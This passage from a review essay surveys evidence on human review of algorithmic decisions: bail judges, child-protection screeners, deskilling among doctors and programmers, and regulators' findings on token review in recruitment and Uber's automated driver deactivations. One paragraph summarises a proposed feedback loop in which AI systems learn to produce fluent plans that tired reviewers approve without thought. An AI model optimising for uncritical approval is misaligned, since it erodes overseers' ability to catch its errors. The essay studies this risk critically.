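The experiment shows that AI can take over one stage of hiring without harming the next. It doesn't show whether the human decision added anything, because people made the decisions for every group of applicants. Random assignment makes the comparison between interviewers fair, but how the rejected applicants would have performed is unknown. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also cautions that studying only one provider, one labour market and one type of job limits how widely the result applies. Jabarian and Henkel themselves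 cite research in which AI agents were less effective than people at debt collection calls.

### Judges who override risk scores

Bail decisions give the clearest comparison between a human reviewer and an algorithm acting alone. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, based on the risk that they would miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so for 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

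A strict judge will release fewer defendants who get into trouble than a lenient one, even if the two are equally good at judging which defendants are risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared the defendants released with the 80% whom the algorithm rated least risky.

This requires knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, and their cases indicate how low-risk defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate this behavior. If they had used only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained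 defendants, they could have concluded only that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was between 0% and 98%.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations on pretrial release. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, and nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

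The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, in similar cases, and had similar years of experience. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

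These results assume that judges are trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, the only outcomes the law in that city lets them consider. A judge who releases a defendant out of mercy would count as making a mistake. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that other aims explain the judges' poor performance.

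Judges who often override an algorithm can still be influenced by it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for instance, expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

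Public scrutiny does not seem to make judges use algorithmic advice better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Child protection workers and wrong scores

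Child protection staff have used similar scores with better results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, and they need a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation when the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is highest. The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as an unplanned seeded error test to see whether screeners had noticed.

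Screeners often made different decisions when the score was wrong. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated about 30% of cases in which the score was right or too high, but almost 60% of those in which it was too low. They were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57% of those that the fault had marked wrongly.

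A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the algorithm should have calculated, not necessarily from the truth about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked the decisions against what investigators found. In the 11–15 range, more than half of investigations led to services when the family's score had been too low, compared with 15% for the other families. This supports the screeners' judgement, but it doesn't solve the selective labels problem, because investigators have no findings for families they never investigated.

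Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found a way to observe both groups. In a Colorado county, they randomised whether teams of social workers could see a similar score when deciding which families to investigate. They linked 4,681 children to statewide hospital records, which include a child's injury whether or not anyone investigated the family.

Teams with the score investigated about as many families as before, but injury-related hospitalisations fell by 29%. This figure covers only children referred in the first year, a restriction the researchers hadn't specified in advance. The main hospital results held for the full sample.

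The teams did not achieve this by following the score, as they didn't investigate more of the children it rated as high-risk. Their notes suggest that they put less effort into piecing together a family's history and focused more on the new allegation and on who had custody. The algorithm did not use the new allegation, so the workers had important information that it lacked. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions alone. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams appeared to prevent at least as much harm, but this estimate is imprecise.

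A newer trial suggests that a score can also help by directing attention to the cases it rates most serious. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Later reports can cover every child, which helps with selective labels, but they measure harm less directly than hospital records do because they depend on someone noticing the harm and reporting it.

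### Why review helps in some places and not in others

Each study supports a different comparison. Only two of them estimate what the AI would have achieved by itself, and none observed it directly.

| Setting | People with AI against people without it | People with AI against AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish breast screening | Better, with fewer readings | Not tested |
| Hiring test | Better | Not tested, but exceptions went with worse hires |
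| AI interviews | Better | Not tested |
| Bail | Not tested | Worse for 90% of judges |
| Colorado child protection | Better | Probably at least as good |
| Northampton child protection | Better | Not tested |

The results in the middle column match the laboratory meta-analyses, in which people with AI beat people alone. The results in the last column are mixed, and the most convincing explanation is the information that people add. Social workers in Colorado knew what the caller had just alleged, which was directly relevant information that the algorithm left out by design. Hiring managers had extra information from interviews and CVs, but apparently gave it too much weight or used it to favour people they liked. Judges also had extra information, but only a few used it well. An organisation that relies on reviewers to add information the system lacks should therefore be able to say what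 that information is and why it predicts the outcome.

A second likely reason is that reviewers get incomplete feedback, because selective labels affect them as well as researchers. A judge who jails a harmless defendant never discovers the mistake, but will find it hard to forget releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. Learning from this experience will make the judge too cautious. The managers in the hiring study generally didn't supervise their hires, so they may not have known that those hired as exceptions were leaving early. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback on their hires, but did not test this.

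Workload is harder to assess, because no study varied it. Bail hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges generally made up their minds beforehand from a written report. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the Allegheny screeners had time to inspect the original records. But the Colorado teams, like the bail judges, decided within minutes. They worked in groups of about six, with one person looking up records while another took notes, so how they organised the work may have mattered more than the time they had.

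Only the Swedish trial used the AI to vary how much human attention each case received. Elsewhere, a person made a decision on every case, including those where the AI was probably right. The bail study suggests a different kind of routing, in which only the best reviewers may override the AI. However, the researchers could estimate the share of good judges but could not reliably identify them, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. An employer whose recruiters each make a few dozen overrides a year is very unlikely to be able to identify the good ones from hiring outcomes alone.

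Reviewing cases one at a time can also miss problems that appear only across many cases. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service, covering about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies. Overall results looked equal across groups but concealed disparities by salary, age and combinations of characteristics.

People resisted wrong advice better in the field than in the laboratory. Most of the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment accepted most of the wrong suggestions, whereas the Allegheny screeners often investigated families whose scores were misleadingly low, possibly in part because they had evidence from outside the algorithm, while the radiologists and the AI were judging the same image. Judges went further and rejected most recommendations to detain, which usually made their results worse. When reviewers have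 their own sources of information, automation bias may therefore be less of a danger than the experiments suggest, and needless overrides may be more of a danger.

Most of these systems were also much simpler than current AI. A score from 1 to 20 takes a second to read and leaves the reviewer to study the case. A language model's summary of the case may replace that study. In research that Jabarian and Henkel cite, generative AI helped customer support staff resolve problems faster, but speed does not show whether staff noticed when its suggestions were wrong.

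The Allegheny screeners also had the advantage of having learned the job before automation, like the plant operators Bainbridge described. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who start the job with the score already in use will be as good at recognising when it is wrong.

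## Evidence on whether workers lose skills

Whether new call screeners in Allegheny will catch wrong scores as well as their predecessors did depends on how working with AI affects skill. People use "deskilling" for three different claims about that effect.

Different claims about AI and skill need different evidence. Experienced doctors may get worse at finding growths in the bowel once software points them out, and showing this requires following the same doctors over time. Trainees who have always had the software may never become good at finding growths, and showing that AI hinders learning requires comparing trainees who learned with and without AI. Hospitals may also change the job so that it demands less of this skill, whether or not any doctor has lost it. Testing individual doctors cannot settle this last claim, which depends on what employers ask people to do.

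### Pilots and accountants

Casner and co-authors (2014) tested Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade by having airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying had mostly held up, even though many rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This second finding is more worrying for office work, which consists almost entirely of mental tasks. The researchers suggested that pilots might keep these skills better if they actively followed what the automation was doing.

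Rinta-Kahila and co-authors (2023) studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied on software for years to keep track of fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, it found that its accountants no longer understood the work well enough to do it. Neither they nor their managers had noticed this loss of skill while the software was running. A study of one firm can't establish how often this happens.

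Both studies concern people who once had the skill, and both are about conventional automation, not today's AI.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence that AI erodes experienced workers' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, they used it on some days and not on others, following a random schedule.

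*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of six percentage points, although the plausible range runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

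The random schedule determined which patients had AI only after the clinics had installed it. The comparison between patients seen before and after installation was not randomized, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, mentions the random assignment and concludes that exposure to AI reduced the doctors' abilities, but the study's design can't support that conclusion.

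At least two other things changed between the two periods. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, and older patients are much more likely to have adenomas. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors working at that pace might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI. The clinics had not recorded how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so the researchers could not check whether the doctors had hurried.

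Budzyń and colleagues point out that the second group also included more men and more sedated patients, which would normally raise the detection rate. After they adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second group than in the first. But the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and no adjustment could correct for any rushed examinations, because haste was not recorded.

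The results with the software switched on give a further reason for doubt. The doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. Their skills may have declined so much that the software could not make up for it, but a simpler explanation is that the patients or the working conditions had changed for everybody. The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at the clinics that started with the highest rates.

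Margondai and colleagues also object that two of the study's secondary results, adenomas per examination and the number of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%. The detection rate fell by about the same proportion, though it was measured more precisely. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but there were only about six per 100 examinations, so the study could have missed a modest change.

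In December 2025 the journal published several letters about the study and a reply from Budzyń and two co-authors, who called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. In one letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a less alarming interpretation. They suggested that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. In their view, this is harmful only if the hospital does not preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong.

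### A Norwegian follow-up

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations as each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

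| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. After the software was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the 31% fall in odds in Poland.

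Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively on the days without them. That would be a habit of attention they could recover from rather than a lost ability. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have kept their skills because they never relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

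The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the mix of patients changed. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline after AI was introduced, but that study also could not separate the effect of AI from growing experience.

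*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. The Norwegian trial suggests the opposite, so a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors remains possible but unproven. A stronger test would introduce AI at different clinics in a random order and measure everyone's unaided work throughout. Changes in patients or workload would then affect clinics with and without AI alike.

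### Learning a new skill with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is better, because researchers can randomly assign who learns with it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's research fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write complete solutions, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

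The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin equate to two grade points. It also did not finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent several minutes writing questions for the AI. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and correcting errors in code), probably because the group without AI got more practice at it. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what was wrong, compared with one error for the median participant with AI.

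This result matters for oversight because a programmer who reviews AI-written code needs to debug it. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of the quiz because they expected remembering syntax to matter less as AI writes more code.

They also watched recordings of the participants' screens and identified six ways of using the AI:

| What the participant did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
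|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

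People who tried to understand the code learned much more, even if the AI had written it. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so the useful effort seems to be thinking rather than typing. But participants chose these approaches for themselves, and the groups were tiny. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, in which case telling other programmers to copy them might achieve little.

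Most participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the study tests how people learn a new tool, not how beginners learn a profession. It lasted about an hour, and the participants did not need to know Trio afterwards. It also had no group that got help from a human colleague, and a senior programmer who supplied the answers might have prevented just as much learning.

### What happens when AI is taken away

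Other experiments have let people work with AI for a while and then removed it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set, with 1,222 online participants. In the first experiment, some people solved 12 fraction problems with a sidebar containing GPT-5, which already had the answers, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

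Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in that experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who could not do fractions could pass this test by copying the AI. In a second experiment, they chose participants using an initial test taken without AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance.

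In the second experiment, 61% of the participants with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the group without AI. This fits Shen and Tamkin's findings, but the comparison is not a fair test of the two approaches. Participants who had AI but ignored it solved 89%, although they had worked unaided, like the group without it. They must have been more capable or more motivated, and those who asked for answers may have been less so.

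Participants received a flat payment and faced no penalty for mistakes, so some may have seen no reason to struggle with fractions once they no longer had help. An accountant whose software fails before a filing deadline has stronger reasons to persist. The experiment shows that ten minutes of easy answers can reduce both practice and effort, which could plausibly keep a skill from developing, but it does not show that anyone lost the ability to do fractions.

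The design of an AI tool can affect its users' skills, according to a trial by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that pupils in the trial who had unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse afterwards than pupils who had never had it. An AI tutor designed to guide pupils towards the answer removed most of the harm. The trial was randomised, unlike the comparisons between people who happened to use AI in different ways.

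Some experiments have found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), some participants used AI to investigate a problem, and all of them then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, and among less-educated participants they did slightly better. But the questions were about the task they had just completed, so participants could do well by remembering it without having learned to investigate the next problem. A study by Karny and colleagues, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, found neither a later loss nor a later gain.

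The best workplace evidence against skill loss is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. Customer support agents who received suggested replies from AI resolved 15% more issues on average. They kept some of their gains when the AI was temporarily unavailable, so they seem to have learned from the suggestions. But remembering good answers to common questions may not help with a problem that neither the agent nor the AI has handled before.

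In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, those with AI did better at unfamiliar data science tasks, but the improvement did not last once they lost access to the AI. Shen and Tamkin report that the researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". These consultants had not lost a skill, since they had never been data scientists, but a manager who sees their output may wrongly conclude that they can now check such work unaided.

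Almost all these experiments measured performance within minutes or hours. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of the research, warns that the immediate effects of withdrawing AI may not reflect lasting change. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* mentions one study that lasted several weeks, in which people's accuracy at the start of each session did not detectably improve and their accuracy on new questions just after using AI declined over time. The experiments also measured how well people do a task alone. None tested whether people who had learned less also caught fewer of an AI's mistakes, which is a more important gap for oversight.

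### Why workers' own reports are not enough

Asking workers whether AI has affected their skills would be much quicker than running an experiment. In a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, especially when they were confident in it. Many readers took this as evidence that AI weakens the ability to think critically.

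The survey cannot show that workers lost skills. Someone who uses a calculator puts less effort into arithmetic but may still be able to do it. The researchers did not test workers' ability before they adopted AI or after they stopped using it. The link with confidence could also run in either direction, since people may trust AI more on tasks that need little thought.

People are also poor judges of what they have learned with AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a board game, some with an AI's help, and then played again unaided. Those who had received help rated their unaided performance higher than the other participants did, although they did not reliably play better. Among those who had help, the people who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026),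 a study of logic puzzles, found that people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they would do alone. Neither an employee's good results with AI nor their confidence is therefore a reliable guide to whether they could manage without it.

Interviews are more useful for finding out which skills to test. Some recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) had used ChatGPT to learn about the technologies in the jobs they were filling, while junior recruiters feared they could not do parts of their work without AI. The same recruiter could therefore get better at understanding a vacancy and worse at assessing an applicant. Deciding well which tasks to hand to AI is also a skill, and the researchers describe recruiters handing over tasks without having thought about which ones to choose.

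### Are jobs demanding less skill?

Braverman predicted that employers would reduce the skill that jobs demand. The tests above can't confirm or refute this because they measure individuals rather than jobs. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) makes a similar prediction about freelancers. It argues that clients now offer more work checking AI output and less work producing things, and that freelancers have no employer to train or mentor them through the change. It is a position paper and does not measure the skill that the new work requires.

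Moving from producing work to checking it doesn't necessarily make a job less skilled. A translator who corrects a good machine translation of a washing machine manual may need less skill than before, but one who has to find a single misleading clause in a fluent contract may need more. At Anthropic, as described earlier, hiring managers began to give more weight to judgement and less to technical expertise. The skills demanded have changed, but it isn't obvious whether the work requires more or less skill overall.

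A job can also still require a skill while fewer people get the chance to learn it. The best recent data on this are from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. It found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest.

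Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly created the gap among young workers by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI mostly to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it mostly to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these are descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for the education occupations require, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

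The figures show even less about skill. A payroll record contains a worker's age, occupation and pay, but not whether the worker can find an error in a set of accounts. The young people employers did hire may be learning faster than their predecessors or hardly at all. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues more broadly that data on AI adoption are far better at showing how people use the skills they already have than whether anyone is forming new ones.

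Fewer junior jobs could lead to a shortage of reviewers even if AI has no effect on how well each person learns. Suppose an audit firm will need ten reviewers with five years' experience, and half its trainees stay that long. It must hire 20 trainees now. If it hires 16, it will have only eight reviewers. Eight will be enough if better AI means the firm needs only seven by then, but it has to decide how many trainees to hire years before it can know that.

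The firm might also hope to recruit experienced staff from its competitors. That works for one firm, but not if all firms cut their trainee intake at once. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), which models how much human skill a firm should keep in reserve, identifies an incentive to keep staff actively involved. Workers value jobs in which they learn, because they can take the skill with them, so a firm that offers such jobs may find it easier to attract them. Involving staff lowers output today if the AI is faster or more accurate, and the firm benefits later, when the AI falls short.

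### Can employers prevent the loss?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents wears away the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires, and they consider the problem urgent. They also describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve plans that are merely fluent, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train the next system, and that system becomes better at producing plans that people approve without thinking.

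The evidence above does not establish the general claim, though each step is plausible. Most of it concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people who supervised agents over months, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but harder work does not necessarily destroy skill, and can build it if the supervisor stays engaged, as Casner's findings on pilots suggest.

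Their paper collects remedies from earlier research and adds some new ones. It calls for others to evaluate them and reports no trial of its own. For preserving skill, the state of the evidence is roughly this:

| Remedy | Evidence that it preserves skill |
|---|---|
| AI that guides people towards an answer | A randomised trial with school pupils; it removed most of the harm to later unaided work |
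| Regular work without AI | No direct trial |
| Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's | Researchers have tested effects on the decision at hand, not on later skill |
| Rotating staff between tasks, or between work with and without AI | No direct trial |
| Checking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise | None; Mitchell and colleagues mark it as a new proposal |

The remedy people propose most often is regular unaided work. Bainbridge suggested it for plant operators, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for hospitals, either in routine work or on a simulator. Another of the letters about the Polish study proposed sessions without AI for trainees. The Polish study gives a reason for caution about this remedy. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, because it was off on some days. If their skills did decline,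 that happened despite far more unaided work than any employer is likely to schedule. If their results fell for some other reason, the study provides no evidence that they needed the practice.

The Polish doctors lacked feedback on those days, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Practice on recorded cases with known answers would provide feedback without withholding a useful tool from patients. Keeping the tool available matters because the inexperienced Norwegians found polyps in more examinations when they had AI. A recruiter could practice the same way, by assessing old applications with known errors in the extracted qualifications and then checking which errors they had missed.

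An employer would also have to make sure that people worked unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite clearer instructions. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. Staff with a backlog of work would have a stronger reason to cheat, unless the employer reduced their workload to make time for the practice.

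Employers may find it easier to control the order in which new staff work. *Managing the Human Fallback* gives the example of the oil company Shell, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. This resembles what the programmers who asked about concepts and solved errors alone did, although nobody has shown that people learn as much when they are required to work this way as when they choose to. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

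When errors are expensive, practice can be worthwhile even if it prevents only a few of them. In the earlier invoice example, 50 of every 1,000 approved invoices were bad, each cost the company £500, and the clerk caught 40% of them. If the clerk's catch rate fell to 30%, the company would pay five more bad invoices and lose another £2,500. If practice took up £500 of the clerk's time for every 1,000 invoices, it would pay for itself by keeping the catch rate two percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. We don't know whether practice would have even that much effect, but a company with enough clerks could find out by giving practice to half of them, chosen at random.

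The practice should also match the skill the company needs. A clerk who only reviews invoices may not need to enter them quickly by hand, and can safely lose that skill. The clerk does need to know what a genuine invoice from each supplier looks like. If the company also expects the clerk to take over when the software fails, both skills are worth keeping.

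## Investigations and court cases about decisions on workers

Surveys rely on an employer's word that a person checked its decisions, but regulators and courts can ask for evidence. In several cases about hiring and dismissal, the evidence did not support what the employer had said.

These cases are a poor guide to how often review fails, because most of them begin with a complaint. A driver whose account stops working notices at once, loses income the same day and can look for others in the same position. A job applicant who receives a rejection can't tell whether anyone read the application, so has little reason to complain. This may be why the court cases here all involve drivers who work through an app, although automated recruitment affects many more kinds of worker.

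### The British inquiry into recruitment

The ICO made recruitment a priority of its AI strategy, so its inquiry did not depend on complaints from applicants. According to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers over a year and found that they mostly used automation early in hiring.

Most of these employers said their software supported decisions but did not make them. They typically required hiring managers to review applicants' "fit" scores on a dashboard and select by hand who would go through to the next stage. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence to the contrary. Managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants, and employers could not consistently show what they had done to prevent this. Some managers rubber-stamped the low scores, and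 in other cases nobody intervened.

The ICO gives an example in which software rates each applicant red, amber or green. The manager can see every rating and every applicant's answers, and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO concludes that the red applicants received solely automated decisions, even though a person entered the rejections.

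Suppose 600 people apply, and the software rates 60 of them green, 140 amber and 400 red. The manager spends five minutes on each green application and on each of 40 amber ones, then rejects everyone else after a glance. As with the recruiter who read 50 of 1,000 files, only the 100 decisions the manager considered had meaningful human involvement. The manager had the same training, screen and authority in all 600 cases, but did not use them in the other 500. One process can therefore include both meaningful and token review, and an employer that describes only its procedure does not show which applicants got which.

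Working like this saves managers time. Reading 100 applications takes just over eight hours at that pace, and reading all 600 would take 50. But the manager's attention goes to the applicants who need it least. If the software wrongly rates someone green, the manager or a later interviewer may notice, but nobody will look again at an application wrongly rated red.

The ICO contrasts this with meaningful involvement, in which a recruiter goes through every applicant's score, profile and answers, along with other information such as CVs, and then decides whether each person should progress. An employer that doesn't have the resources to do this can automate its rejections openly and offer the legal safeguards instead. The problem in the inquiry was that an employer that believes its software only supports decisions has no reason to offer those safeguards, so applicants rated red may get neither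 a proper review nor any notice that they could ask for one.

Hiring managers and psychologists also help to choose which qualities the software assesses, such as resourcefulness, and how much weight each one gets. The ICO does not count this design work as involvement here either, although it arguably influences the results far more than a manager who glances at a score. A psychologist who set the weights in January has no opportunity to notice if the software transcribes a recorded answer wrongly in March.

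In an earlier review of developers, the ICO found that many companies selling recruitment tools had not intended them to make decisions either. It warned then that employers could use the scores to make decisions anyway. Software can therefore in effect reject applicants with low scores even when the vendor and the employer both honestly describe it as decision support.

The inquiry is better evidence of how review fails than of how often it fails. The ICO describes what "most" employers believed and what it "frequently" saw, but gives no counts. It wrote to 16 organisations, all of which have committed to acting on its recommendations, but it chose them because they were likely to be making automated decisions, so they can't be used to estimate a national rate. The inquiry also did not establish how many of the rejected applicants deserved an interview. A manager who glances at 400 red ratings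 may reject 400 unsuitable people, but the failure would still matter because neither the manager nor the employer could know that they were unsuitable.

### Uber's automated deactivations

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on behalf of Uber drivers to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the complaint covered the information drivers received, transfers of their data out of the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the app. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 over the information and €290 million in 2024 over the transfers.

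On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a third fine against Uber in the case, €824,990,000 for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the investigation to 171 French drivers. The authority found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts without any human involvement, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Accounts were deactivated temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the low ratings persisted.

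Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples of the fraud signals, such as detours that seemed intended only to raise the fare. Uber said that suspensions based on these signals were usually brief, and that a person reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud. It also said it had never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding about drivers with low ratings. An appeal could settle that disagreement.

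The fact that a suspension was short is a weaker defence than it may seem. A driver who earns €600 over a six-day week loses €300 in a three-day suspension, and doesn't get it back even if the software mistook a road closure for a detour. A review on the fourth day can restore the account but comes too late to prevent the loss.

Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying that few drivers were affected and that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year of the period and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026), the authority has not published the total number of drivers affected.

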